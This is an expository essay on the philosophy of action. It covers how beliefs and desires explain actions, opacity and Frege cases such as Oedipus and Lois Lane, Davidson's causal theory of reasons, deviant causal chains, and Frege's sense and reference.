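# Belief-desire explanations of action and the problem of propositional attitudes

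## Explaining an action by a belief and a desire

People explain what someone does by citing what that person believes and wants. For example, a man's walk to the fridge makes sense to anyone who knows that he wants a drink and believes there is one in the fridge. The general pattern is that someone wants X, believes that doing A will bring about X, and so does A. People use the same pattern to predict actions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Jay, who wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party this evening. Anyone who knows this will expect Jay to stay away. He may still go if he wants something at the party more than he wants to avoid Sally, so a good prediction also requires knowing roughly how strong the person's desires are.

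Philosophers call states such as believing, wanting, hoping and intending *propositional attitudes*. We typically report such a state with a verb and a clause that gives what the person believes or wants, as in "Galileo believes that the earth moves" or "Pia hopes that it will rain". The clause expresses a *proposition*, which can be true or false and which different people can believe. Galileo would have put his belief in Italian, but an English speaker who believes that the earth moves believes the same thing. Philosophers disagree about what propositions are made of.

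To believe a proposition is to take it to be true. "Desire" has a wider use in this literature than in ordinary speech. Here it covers everything Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, counted as "pro attitudes" towards actions of a certain kind, including wants, urges, moral views, aesthetic principles and economic prejudices. Someone who visits a dull relative out of duty has a desire in this sense. So does a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint. He may not think drinking it is worth doing, even when he gives in.

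Beliefs and desires differ in their *direction of fit*. A belief is meant to match the world, and if it does not, it is false and the person should change it. A desire is unsatisfied until the world changes to match it. The usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), the book that founded the modern philosophy of action. A man goes round a town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopping list has butter on it and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he would hardly correct it by writing "margarine" on the list. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record. A desire is like the shopper's list and a belief is like the detective's, but this comparison came later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* points out that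 Anscombe was contrasting two ways of knowing what happens, and that philosophers began to read a thesis about beliefs and desires into the passage starting with John Searle's work in 1975.

### One act under several descriptions

An act has many features that the agent did not have in mind. A woman who turns on a light does so at a precise moment and with a particular movement of the hand, but she did not specifically want that moment or that movement. As Davidson observed, any of an indefinitely large number of acts would have satisfied her desire. People can therefore describe her act truly in ways that have nothing to do with why she did it.

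Anscombe made this point with a man sawing a plank, in a passage that God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention* reprints. The man is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks, making a squeaky noise and making a great deal of sawdust. Sawing Smith's plank is the same act as sawing the plank in front of him, but he may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's. Anscombe's test is to ask him "Why are you doing that?" under each description in turn. His act is intentional under a description if he answers with a reason, but not if he replies that he was not aware he was doing it. ("No particular reason" also shows that the act is intentional, because he accepts that the question applies to him.) An act is thus *intentional under a description*, meaning that it can be intentional when described in one way but not when described in another.

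The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) uses another of her cases to show how the answers to a series of such "Why?" questions form an order. A man is moving his arm up and down because he is pumping water, and he is pumping water because he is replenishing the house's supply. One can restate each step as a desire and a belief. For example, he pumps because he wants to replenish the supply and believes that pumping will do it. He is also contracting certain muscles and making the pump click in a noticeable rhythm, but if he is unaware of the clicking, the explanation includes no desire to make it and no belief about how to make it.

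Donald Davidson, the American philosopher whose essays shaped the later debate, rejected much of Anscombe's account. Hunter notes in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge* that he kept the idea that a reason explains an act only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, someone flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counted this as one act with four descriptions. "She wanted to turn on the light" explains why she flipped the switch but not why she alerted the prowler, even though the two were the same act.

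Some philosophers still count several acts where Anscombe and Davidson counted one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* also describes a man who intentionally causes himself to trip. The movement that sends him over is intentional, but the tripping that follows is involuntary and presumably not intentional under any description. Yet without the tripping, he would not have tripped himself. Cases like this make it hard to say exactly which events a description covers, but they don't undermine the simpler observation that a reason can explain an action under one description and not under another.

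### Where substitution fails

Under the logical rule for identity, if *a* is *b*, then whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*. More exactly, from *a* = *b* and a sentence φ(*a*) that contains the name *a*, one may infer φ(*b*), the result of replacing *a* with *b* in at least one place. Istanbul is Constantinople, and Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so Constantinople straddles Europe and Asia. It is hard to see how the rule could fail, since there is only one city and it either straddles the two continents or does not.

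Now take Oedipus, in Greek legend the son of King Laius of Thebes and his wife Jocasta. His father had him abandoned as a baby because of a prophecy, and the king of Corinth brought him up. Oedipus later heard a prophecy of his own, that he would be his father's killer and his mother's husband, and according to Mythopedia's *Oedipus* he left Corinth to keep it from coming true. He came to Thebes, having killed Laius without knowing who he was, and married Jocasta. Shortly before the wedding, one could have argued:

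- Oedipus intends to marry Jocasta.
- Jocasta is Oedipus's mother.
- So Oedipus intends to marry his mother.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion, as most people would understand it, is false, since marrying his mother is what Oedipus has been trying to avoid. After the wedding, the parallel argument with "married" in place of "intends to marry" is sound: he married Jocasta, she was his mother, and so he married his mother.

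A place in a sentence is an *opaque context* if such a replacement there can make a true sentence false, and a *transparent context* if it can't. "Oedipus married ..." is transparent, and "Oedipus intends to marry ..." is opaque.

Oedipus does not know who Jocasta is, which explains what goes on in his mind but does not block the inference, because neither of the rule's two premises is about what he knows. *Frege's Problem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the point with Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly but does not know that he is her colleague Clark Kent. If the rule held for reports of what people realise, we could use it to conclude that she does know. Lois surely realises that Superman is Superman, and Superman is Clark Kent, so replacing the second "Superman" with "Clark Kent" would show that Lois realises that Superman is Clark Kent.

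Lois's case also avoids a complication in Oedipus's. On some logicians' analysis, descriptions such as "his mother" are not names, so the rule would not strictly apply to them. The problem still arises with "Superman" and "Clark Kent", which are both proper names.

None of this shows that one thing can both have and lack a property, because replacing a name can also change what the rest of the sentence means. The philosopher W. V. Quine used the example of the painter Barbarelli, who was known as Giorgione, "big George". Giorgione was so called because of his size, but it is false that Barbarelli was so called because of his size, since "so" now refers to the name "Barbarelli". The mistake is clear in this example, but philosophers don't agree on what goes wrong in reports of belief and intention. Some even hold that the conclusion about Lois is true, and that it sounds false only because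 she would never put it that way.

An ambiguity helps make that position tempting. Someone at Thebes who knew the whole story might have said, in horror, "His mother is the woman he intends to marry!", and this would have been true. A report of this kind is *de re* (Latin for "about the thing"). It identifies the person the intention concerns in words the speaker chooses, whether or not Oedipus would accept them. A *de dicto* report ("about what is said") also captures how Oedipus thinks of her, so if he would reject the wording, that is at least some reason to think the report false. Replacing one term with another for the same person can therefore make a true *de dicto* report false, but not a true *de re* one. "Oedipus intends to marry his mother" can be heard either way, though it is usually heard as *de dicto*. When a reader of a philosophy website asked whether Oedipus, in killing Laius,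 intended to kill his father, Smith (2012) replied that the question raises this same distinction.

In a *Frege case*, someone thinks of one thing in two ways without realising that it is one thing. These cases are named after the German logician Gottlob Frege, who raised the problem in 1892. Lois thinks of the same man as the hero in the red cape and as the reporter in her office. Oedipus thinks of the same woman as the queen he is to marry and as the mother he must not marry.

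Opacity also occurs outside attitudes, for example after "could have". Suppose that a collector's garage holds three Bentley racing cars and no other cars, and that Bentley never built any more. The cars in the garage are then exactly the Bentley racing cars. There could have been a Bugatti among the cars in the garage, but there could not have been a Bugatti among the Bentley racing cars. Logicians explain this with *possible worlds*, complete ways things could be. The two phrases apply to the same cars in the actual world but to different cars in some other possible world, so one cannot swap them after "could have". This explanation does not cover all beliefs if, as Saul Kripke argued, a proper name picks out the same individual in every possible world. On his view, there is no possible world in which Superman and Clark Kent are different men, yet Lois believes different things about Superman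 and about Clark Kent.

A second peculiarity of attitudes is that their objects need not exist. An explorer can search for a fountain of eternal youth but cannot stumble across one, because there is none. Anscombe (1981), in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, compared worshipping with biting. "The Greeks worshipped Zeus" is true, although there is no Zeus. A sentence of the form "X bit ...", with a real person for X, can be true only if what fills the gap names something real. Anscombe objected to the reply that the Greeks at least had a real idea of Zeus, because they did not worship an idea, just as someone who thinks of Winston Churchill is thinking of the man and not of an idea of him. "He was looking for the fountain" explains the explorer's voyage, which really happened, so the explanation cannot depend on a relation between him and an actual fountain.

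A verb can have one of the two peculiarities without the other. *Intensional Transitive Verbs*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a thirsty man who believes that water quenches thirst and that H₂O is a kind of rat poison. He wants water and does not want H₂O. But he needs H₂O, whatever he believes about it, so "H₂O" can replace "water" after "needs" but not after "wants". "Needs" still has the other peculiarity, because one can need something that does not exist, as a team may need a better coach when there is none to be had. What the man wants, rather than what he needs, explains what he drinks, since he will refuse a glass labelled "H₂O" however badly he needs it.

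### How the problem enters the explanation of action

Oedipus went through a wedding ceremony with Jocasta because he wanted to marry her and believed that the ceremony would marry him to her. This is an ordinary explanation, and a good one as far as it goes. If "his mother" replaces "Jocasta", the explanation becomes that he wanted to marry his mother and believed that the ceremony would marry him to his mother. On the *de dicto* reading, both attitude reports are then false and don't explain his action. They would also mislead anyone trying to predict his behaviour, since a man who wants above all not to marry his mother, and who believes that a ceremony will marry him to her, can be expected to avoid the ceremony.

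There was only one wedding, and what Oedipus did at it is the same however we describe it. Davidson drew the same contrast with Hamlet, who intentionally kills the man behind the arras but does not intentionally kill Polonius, though Polonius is the man behind the arras and there is only one killing. Hamlet is the agent of that killing however it is described, but whether he did it intentionally depends on the description. Davidson therefore denied that intentional actions form a class, since the same killing would have to be both in the class and outside it.

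Davidson's account of reasons makes an explanation depend on how the act is described. A *primary reason* for an act, under a description *d*, must consist of a pro attitude towards acts with a certain property and a belief that this act, under *d*, has that property. Oedipus favoured, say, acts with the property of being a marriage to the queen of Thebes. He believed that his act had this property under the description "marrying Jocasta", but he had no such belief about it under the description "marrying my mother". The opacity here differs a little from that of "intends". Oedipus could have intended to marry Jocasta and died before the wedding, but "he married her because he wanted to" is true only if he did marry her. Because the explanation depends both on the wording and on the act having occurred, Davidson called such descriptions only "quasi-intensional".

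Anyone who explains actions by beliefs and desires also takes on the logical problem that propositional attitudes raise, as Davidson admitted. He proposed that a person is the agent of an event if some description of what he did makes it true that he did it intentionally. He was not satisfied with this proposal, because it brings in sentences and descriptions where one would expect only people and events. He thought a better one would require an account of what sentences about propositional attitudes mean.

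Philosophers who accept all this still disagree about how attitudes explain actions. Davidson held that Oedipus's desire and belief caused him to marry, while others hold that citing them makes sense of the marriage without naming a cause. Philosophers also disagree about the objects of attitudes. Bertrand Russell at one time thought the proposition that Jocasta is a widow contained Jocasta herself, whereas Frege thought it contained a way of thinking of her. Another dispute is whether having a belief consists in having a sentence-like representation in the head or in a pattern in what the person does, and a few philosophers doubt that there are any beliefs. Logicians and decision theorists have to choose whether to model these states with possible worlds or with numbers for how strongly someone believes and wants a thing, given that the people they are modelling can fail to notice that two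 names belong to one woman.

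## The view that beliefs and desires cause the actions they explain

In the 1950s many philosophers thought that a person's reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, gives the example "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". On this view, even that sentence does not name a cause of the kneeling. Davidson's article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) overturned the consensus so thoroughly that philosophers now often treat its conclusion as obvious. Before that consensus, philosophers since at least Descartes had mostly held that a voluntary movement is one caused by a mental event, as Alvarez (2013) points out in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*.

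### The argument from "because"

Davidson claimed that whenever a reason explains an act, one can work out, at least in outline, a primary reason for the act (a pair of a pro attitude and a belief, as described above). He also claimed that the primary reason is the act's cause.

People rarely state a primary reason in full. A sailor easing the jib may say that this will stop the mainsail from backing, without adding that she wants to stop it. Someone who leaves a party out of claustrophobia wants to get away from what she fears and believes that leaving will do it. A man who flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light need not mention his belief that the switch will do it, but without that belief the desire would not explain why he flipped it.

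The argument for the causal claim starts from the fact that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a man exercises, wants to lose weight, and thinks exercise will help. He may still be exercising only to please his doctor. Something must therefore distinguish "he exercised, and he wanted to lose weight" from "he exercised because he wanted to lose weight". Davidson proposed that the "because" sentence is true only if the desire and the belief caused the exercise.

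Someone can have two reasons for an act but act on only one of them. In another of Davidson's examples, a poisoner wants to save Charles pain and also wants him out of the way. Each desire, with the belief that poison will satisfy it, makes the poisoning reasonable from her point of view. But she may have acted on only one of these desires, and she may be wrong about which. If explaining an act only required showing why it seemed reasonable to the agent, both desires would explain the poisoning equally well.

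*Davidson's “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”* (Speaks, 2004) sums up the main support for the causal view as the lack of any real alternative. The alternative in 1963 was that a reason explains an act by placing it in a larger pattern. A. I. Melden, one of Davidson's main targets, discussed a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. Describing the movement as signalling relates it to the rules of the road, which helps a puzzled observer understand it. Davidson agreed that reasons redescribe acts in this way. But a driver may be approaching a turn, know that he ought to signal and how to do it, and raise his arm at that moment to wave to a friend. The whole pattern is present, but he did not raise his arm because of the rule.

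Melden also asked which event was supposed to cause the action, since a desire to drive safely may last for years but the driver's arm goes up at a particular moment. Davidson replied that people often cite lasting conditions as causes, as when they say a plate broke because it had a crack, although something must also have struck it. In the driver's case, the event was noticing that the turn was coming up. Bij de Weg objects in *Reason and the structure of Davidson’s “Desire-Belief Model”* that the primary reason then leaves out part of the explanation. It includes the man's desire to have the light on, but not what made him want it on, presumably the dark room. Davidson could count noticing the dark as the event that set off the desire, but someone who asks why the man flipped the switch may well be asking about the dark.

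### Whether a logical link rules out a causal one

The objection Davidson's opponents pressed hardest was that causes must be logically distinct from their effects. We can learn only from experience that striking a match lights it, whereas a tendency to turn on a light seems to be part of what it is to want to turn it on. On this view, a reason and an act that are logically connected cannot also be cause and effect.

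One version of the objection is that giving the driver's reason redescribes his action. When we learn his reason, we learn that raising his arm was a signal, so there appears to be one event with two descriptions, and an event cannot cause itself. Davidson answered that people often describe events by their causes. A doctor who calls an injury a burn has said what caused it, but the heat and the injury are still two things.

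His more general reply was that logical relations hold between descriptions, whereas causal relations hold between events. Suppose that *A* caused *B*. Then *A* is the cause of *B*, so we can also say "The cause of *B* caused *B*". We can know without experience that this sentence is true if *B* had a cause. But it describes the same causal relation as "*A* caused *B*", whose truth we may have to discover by experiment. A logical link between two descriptions therefore doesn't show that the events they describe aren't causally related.

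Davidson also doubted that the link between desire and action is as tight as his opponents supposed. Neither "I wanted to turn on the light" nor "I turned on the light" entails the other. Even if wanting to turn on the light meant, by definition, that one would do whatever one believed would turn it on, the desire could still explain the act as solubility explains why sugar dissolves. "It dissolved because it is soluble" is not very informative, but it rules out other explanations. Davidson thought desires explain somewhat more than this, since they also show themselves in feelings and in acts other than the ones they give reasons for. These replies answer an objection to the causal view, but the positive case for it still rests on the argument from "because".

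### Causes without strict laws

David Hume held that if one event causes another, events like the first are always followed by events like the second. H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré, who wrote on causation in the law, objected that acting for a reason does not imply such a regularity. A man may hand over his wallet because a robber threatened him, and nothing follows about what he would do if he were threatened again.

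Davidson agreed that nobody has precise laws about threats and wallets, and he thought nobody ever would. But he argued that Hume's principle could mean either that "*A* caused *B*" implies a law stated in the very terms used for *A* and *B*, or only that some law covers the two events under some description. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. There is no law relating events reported on page 5 to events reported on page 13, and no strict law relating hurricanes to catastrophes. The laws that cover the case belong to physics. In the same way, the laws that cover a desire and an act may describe both as events in the nervous system.

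In "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson argued that strict laws linking mind and body are impossible. Under such a law, a thing would have the mental property *M* if and only if it had the physical property *P*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* sets out his reasoning. When we decide what someone believes, we have to make that person's attitudes as a whole reasonably coherent, but nothing comparable constrains us when we decide what state a brain is in. A strict law would require us to attribute a belief whenever the brain was in state *P*, however badly that belief fitted with everything else the person thought and did.

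He did not expect strict laws within psychology either. His example was the truism that a man who wants to eat an acorn omelette generally will if he has the opportunity and no other desire overrides this one. The truism is a little like the law for a body falling in a vacuum, but a physicist can tell in advance whether there is a vacuum and can correct for the air if there isn't, while we often can't tell whether another desire will override until the man eats the omelette.

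Davidson thus held three things together:

- Some mental events cause physical events, as when noticing a turn leads a driver to raise his arm.
- If one event causes another, a strict law covers them under some description.
- No strict law covers events under a mental description.

It follows that a mental event that causes a movement must also have a physical description, since only then can a strict law cover it. So it is a physical event, although no law matches kinds of mental event with kinds of physical event. Davidson called this position *anomalous monism*. It is monism because there is only one sort of event, and anomalous because no strict laws govern the mental as such.

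Jaegwon Kim and others objected that this leaves the mental side of the event with no causal role. If the law applies to the driver's noticing only as a change in his brain, the fact that he noticed a turn seems to make no difference to what his arm does. Davidson replied that events cause one another however we describe them, and that it is a mistake to ask which description was responsible for the effect. That reply defends the claim that a desire caused an act, but it helps less with the poisoner, where we wanted to know whether she acted *for* a certain reason. One of Davidson's own cases shows that a reason can cause an act without the person acting for that reason.

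### The climber who lets go

A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and this belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. They cause the very movement that they give him a reason to make, but he does not choose to let go, and he does not let go intentionally.

As Speaks notes, Davidson's account says that a person does something for a reason *only if* the person has a primary reason for it and that reason causes the act. The climber meets both conditions, but he is not a counterexample to an "only if" claim. Davidson had warned in a 1963 footnote that his conditions were not jointly sufficient, though at the time he expected someone to complete them. To turn the account into a definition, one would have to add that the attitude and belief cause the act *in the right way*,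 and say what the right way is without mentioning intention or acting for a reason. Philosophers call the wrong ways *deviant causal chains*.

Some causal chains depart from the agent's plan outside the body. In an example of Daniel Bennett's, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. David Armstrong suggested that an agent brings about an effect intentionally only if it comes about roughly as the agent had reasoned it would. The gunman had reasoned that the bullet would kill the victim, not that pigs would trample him, so on this proposal he did not kill him intentionally.

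The climber's case is harder because the causal chain goes wrong between his attitudes and his movement. Davidson saw that the same problem would arise even if the desire and belief had to cause the loosening through a further desire to loosen his hold now, since that new desire might itself unnerve him. He wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an act to be the reasons for it.

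Speaks describes a strategy later philosophers have tried, which treats basic and non-basic acts separately. A *basic* act, such as opening a hand, is one that a person doesn't do by doing something else. For non-basic acts, attitudes cause the act in the right way when they cause it according to the agent's plan, much as Armstrong proposed. For basic acts, the attitudes must also go on controlling the movement while it happens. This gives the expected answer about the climber, because a man letting go on purpose would open his fingers further if the rope stuck and close them if he changed his mind, but a man whose grip fails from nerves does neither. It also meets Harry Frankfurt's complaint, which Hunter quotes, that causal theories look for the difference between acting and mere happening in earlier events instead of in what is going on at the time. But reflexes also adjust a grip as it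 slips, so the guidance has to come from the agent's attitudes. Since an attitude might produce each small adjustment through a fresh attack of nerves, the account must add that the attitudes guide the hand in the right way, which is the phrase it was meant to explain.

Brewer (1995) argues in *Mental causation* that the climber's desire and belief give him a reason to let go, but that their giving him a reason plays no part in causing the movement. A sudden thought of his children might have shaken him just as badly without being a reason to let go. When someone acts *for* a reason, by contrast, the act happens partly because the attitudes make it reasonable. This seems right about the climber, but it is not the definition Davidson was looking for, and it is in tension with anomalous monism, which holds that strict laws cover the attitudes only as physical events.

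One could also appeal to what the climber knows. Someone who lets go on purpose normally knows it without having to watch his own hand, whereas the climber finds out that his grip is failing. Hunter argues that Davidson had this answer available. Besides the general belief in the primary reason, Davidson required the agent to have a belief about the particular act while doing it. Hunter suggests two possible reasons why Davidson did not use this requirement here. Perhaps he wanted to know what makes one set of reasons rather than another the explanation of an act, which awareness of the act does not settle. Or perhaps he thought that this belief *is* the act, so that whatever causes one causes the other. The requirement must in any case be weak, because in "Intending" Davidson described someone who presses hard on a page to make ten legible carbon copies with no confidence that he is succeeding,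 yet makes them intentionally if he does succeed.

A more modest response is that neuroscience might find out how a reason must cause an action for a person to act for that reason. Speaks compares this with a common view of perception. To see a vase, a person must have an experience that the vase causes in the right way, and a philosopher may leave it to the science of vision to find out what that way is. But Speaks asks whether Davidson's "because" would then be any better explained than that of his opponents. The climber example shows that nobody can yet define acting for a reason in terms of causes, but it doesn't show that reasons aren't causes, and the two-motive poisoner remains a good argument that they are.

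### Explaining an act without naming a cause

Davidson's climber resembles a case in Anscombe's *Intention*. Someone is asked "Why did you knock the cup off the table?" and answers that he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. Anscombe called this a *mental cause*, meaning something in his mind that produced the movement and that he can report, but that is not a reason for knocking over a cup. Davidson thought that acting for a reason was a special case of mental causation, while Anscombe thought it was something else altogether. In "The Causation of Action" (1983), she called it a mistake to treat the relation between an act and the intention it carries out as causal.

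In Anscombe's view, a reason explains an action by showing what the agent is up to, as the answers of the man at the pump do. His act is intentional because of his own grasp of what he is doing, which she calls "knowledge without observation", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Deviant causal chains do not threaten this account because it does not define action in terms of causes. The poisoner is a harder case because her act serves both of her aims and she may be sincerely mistaken about which one she is acting on, so her own answer cannot always establish why she acted.

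Later non-causalists such as Scott Sehon look instead at what the agent would have done had things been different. If the poisoner would have put the cup down on hearing that Charles's pain had stopped, she was acting to spare him pain. If she would have gone ahead, she was acting to get him out of the way. This is a sensible test, and a causalist can use it too. But the non-causalist has difficulty explaining why she would have done one rather than the other without saying that one desire, and not the other, was producing her behaviour.

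Lilian O'Brien takes a different line, which concedes a good deal to Davidson. In *Action explanation and its presuppositions* (O'Brien 2018), she asks what people take for granted when they seek or offer a reason for an act. Someone who asks "What was your reason for flipping the switch?" assumes that the person flipped it for some reason. If the movement was a spasm, the question has no answer. She argues that the causal features of attitudes matter only to whether such presuppositions hold, and that attitudes explain an act through their rational features, that is, by making it reasonable. In a causal explanation, the causal features would have to help explain the act, so she concludes that giving a reason is not giving a causal explanation. She presented an earlier statement of the argument as a way to accommodate the appeal of Davidson's challenge without accepting causalism.

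The light switch example suits this argument well. "I wanted to turn on the light" tells the questioner what the man saw in flipping the switch, and hardly anyone who hears it learns anything about causes. The poisoner is a harder case. An investigator who already knows that the poisoner had both desires, and that each would have made the act reasonable to her, still wants to know which one she acted on. The missing information seems to be about what produced the act. O'Brien could reply that the investigator has moved from asking why she did it to asking whether a proposed explanation's presupposition holds. But it is hard to see this as a change of subject, since the investigator would still ask, "Why did she do it?"

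### Why a belief would need a desire

Davidson assumed that a primary reason contains both a pro attitude and a belief. Philosophers call this assumption *Humean*, after Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions. Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, gave the best-known argument for it, which uses the contrast in direction of fit:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
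2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. A state that the world must fit is a desire.
4. So to have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a desire.

The explanation needs a belief because a goal alone does not determine which act to perform. A thirsty man who has no idea where to find water has nothing in particular to do about his thirst. Someone who denies that reasons are causes could accept this argument. Neil Sinhababu defends a stronger Humean view, which adds that reasoning can produce a new desire only if it starts from a desire one already has.

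Smith replaced the metaphor of fit with a difference in how beliefs and desires behave. When a person perceives that not-*p*, a belief that *p* tends to disappear, whereas a desire that *p* tends to last and disposes the person to bring *p* about. For example, someone who believes that the window is shut stops believing it when they see that it is open, but someone who wants it shut gets up and shuts it.

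As a definition this is too simple. A gambler may still believe that his system works after a long run of losses, and a half-hearted supporter may stop wanting a team to win once it falls behind, but the first state is still a belief and the second was still a desire. The word "perceives" also causes trouble. If perceiving that not-*p* includes believing it, the definition of belief is circular. If it means only that things look that way, the definition is false, because a straight stick in water looks bent to people who know about refraction, and they still believe it is straight. One can answer some of these cases by saying how a belief *ought* to respond to evidence, but the definition then no longer describes only what the states dispose people to do.

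A more serious objection is that one state might have both directions of fit. Philosophers call such states "besires", and moral convictions are the most common candidate. A woman who is convinced that adultery is wrong takes something to be true, and the conviction also seems enough by itself to keep her faithful. Smith answered that the idea is incoherent, because a besire that *p* would have to tend both to disappear and to last when the person perceives that not-*p*. Danielle Bromwich pointed out in 2010 that this follows only if the state has the same content in both roles. The woman would give up her conviction if she met a decisive reason to think it false, but the conviction disposes her to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong. The two contents differ, so there is no contradiction.

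The Humean can still appeal to cases where conviction persists without motivation. Someone in a deep depression may be as convinced as ever that she ought to ring her mother, yet feel no inclination to do it, which suggests that the conviction and the motivation are separate states. But depression is also a problem for Smith's account of desire, because some patients say that they badly *want* to do things but have no motivation to do them. A Humean may reply that the motivation is there but too faint to notice. That is possible, but if Humeans give this reply whenever a patient reports no motivation, no such report could count against the theory.

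A recent challenge comes from *predictive processing*, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and reduces its errors either by revising the prediction or by moving the body so that the prediction comes true. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) describe the theory as anti-Humean because it requires only a web of probabilistic beliefs to guide perception and action. Critics reply with the "dark room" problem. A creature that only reduced its errors should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing would surprise it, but people don't behave like that. Defenders can reply that people have a deep-seated expectation that they will be fed and active, which would not be met in the dark room. But if a person keeps this expectation despite the evidence of an empty stomach, and it leads them to go out for food, it is a desire by Smith's test.

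### Whether reasons are states of mind at all

Smith and Davidson both used "reason" for something in the agent's psychology. Yet Davidson began his article by saying that a reason leads us to see some feature or consequence of the act that appealed to the agent, and a feature of an act is not a mental state. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, traces much of the later confusion to this ambiguity. People use "reason" for what really counts in favour of an act, for what the agent took to count in favour of it, and for whatever explains it.

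Jonathan Dancy and Maria Alvarez hold that the reasons for which people act are not mental states. In one of Alvarez's examples, someone waters her plants at dusk because water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine. That fact about water is her reason. She has to know it to act on it, but she sees the fact, not her knowledge of it, as favouring dusk. Likewise, the man at the light switch would probably say he flipped it because it was dark, not because he believed it was dark.

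Hieronymi considers a case of false belief in which Erin leaves the room because she thinks the meeting is over when it is not. She does not leave on a whim, so she acts for a reason. But that reason cannot be the fact that the meeting is over, because it is not over.

Dancy accepts the consequence most philosophers would try to avoid. He holds that what explains Erin's leaving is that the meeting was over, even though it wasn't. He therefore has to deny that only truths can explain, which Hieronymi calls a "steep cost". He wants to keep the agent's own reason in the explanation. If Erin's belief explains her leaving when she is wrong, it would seem to explain it just as well when she is right, and the actual end of the meeting would then not be part of the explanation. Thomas Nagel had a related worry. He thought that if the whole explanation is that beliefs and desires caused her to leave,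 it is doubtful that she acted for a reason at all.

Alvarez can handle Erin's mistake more easily, because she does not assume that the agent's reason and the reason that explains the act are always the same. Erin took the end of the meeting to count in favour of leaving. The fact that she *thought* it had ended explains why she left. That fact is about her mind, but a fact about a mental state is not itself a mental state, just as the fact that a plate has a crack in it is not a crack. Erin's mistake is thus a strong objection to Dancy's view but only a weak one to the claim that reasons aren't mental states. That claim also fits how people deliberate. When Erin wonders whether to go, she checks whether the meeting is over rather than examining her beliefs. Hieronymi notes exceptions, such as a gathering where the speaker has asked everyone who does not share the congregation's beliefs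 to leave.

How much this damages the causal theory depends on which version one holds. Alvarez separates the claim that a reason *is* a mental state or event that causes the act from the claim that explaining an act by a reason is giving a causal explanation. If reasons are facts, the first claim is false, but the second may survive, and some causalists hold only the second. Davidson's question also arises in a new form. Erin may have thought the meeting was over and also been bored, and if she left because of only one of these, something must make that true.

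In her own account, Hieronymi tries to keep the agent's reasons central without settling whether the explanation is causal. She proposes that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. To act for certain reasons is to use them to settle for oneself the question of whether to act, thereby forming an intention, which one then executes. The considerations need not be true, so Erin can leave for a reason even though she settled the question by relying on something false. The climber never settled the question of whether to let go, so he did not let go for a reason. But Hieronymi leaves open how an intention is related to the movement that executes it, and the example can be changed so that the climber does decide to let go, but is so appalled by his decision that his grip fails before he can act.

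## Two accounts of what is believed

Erin left the room because she believed that the meeting was over. What she believed is a proposition, and philosophers disagree about what propositions consist of. They have argued mainly about beliefs concerning particular people and things, since these beliefs give rise to Frege cases. In 1904 Frege wrote to Bertrand Russell that Mont Blanc, with its snowfields, is not part of the thought that Mont Blanc is more than 4,000 metres high. He held that the thought contains a way of thinking of the mountain instead. Russell replied that the mountain itself is part of the thought.

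### Frege's ways of thinking

"Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" ascribe the same property to the same man, so they are either both true or both false. Yet Lois accepts one and rejects the other. Frege concluded that a name has a *sense* as well as a *reference*. The reference of "Superman" is the man, and its sense is a way of thinking of him. Whether a sentence is true depends on the references of its words, but the proposition it expresses consists of their senses. Lois can therefore believe the proposition that Superman is strong without believing the proposition that Clark Kent is strong.

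The best argument for this view starts from the fact that Lois is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Lois understands "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is not strong", and on reflection she sincerely accepts both.
2. Anyone who accepts a sentence in this way believes the proposition it expresses.
3. If a name contributes only the man it names, these two sentences express a proposition and its negation.
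4. Anyone who believes a proposition and its negation at the same time is irrational.
5. Lois is not irrational.
6. So a name contributes something other than the man it names.

Premise 5 is hard to deny, because Lois has not reasoned badly. She could not find her mistake by thinking harder, only by learning that Clark Kent is Superman. A companion argument starts from her refusal to accept "Clark Kent is strong". Suppose this refusal shows that she does not believe the proposition the sentence expresses. If "Superman is strong", which she accepts, expresses the same proposition, then anyone who describes her accurately must contradict himself by saying both that she believes it and that she doesn't.

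Frege also had to explain sentences that report beliefs. He proposed that after "Lois believes that", a name refers to its ordinary sense rather than to the man. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" then refer to different things in this position, so the logical rule for identity does not permit swapping them. On this view, the rule has no exceptions, and the argument about Lois misapplies it.

The drawback is that words change their reference when they come after "believes that". Davidson objected to this in 1968, defending the principle, now called *semantic innocence*, that a word refers to the same thing inside a belief report as outside it. Pronouns seem to support him. In "Jill raced Jack to the well, and Jack believes that she won", "she" takes its reference from "Jill", which stands outside the report and refers to a woman. So "she" should also refer to the woman, not to a way of thinking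 of her.

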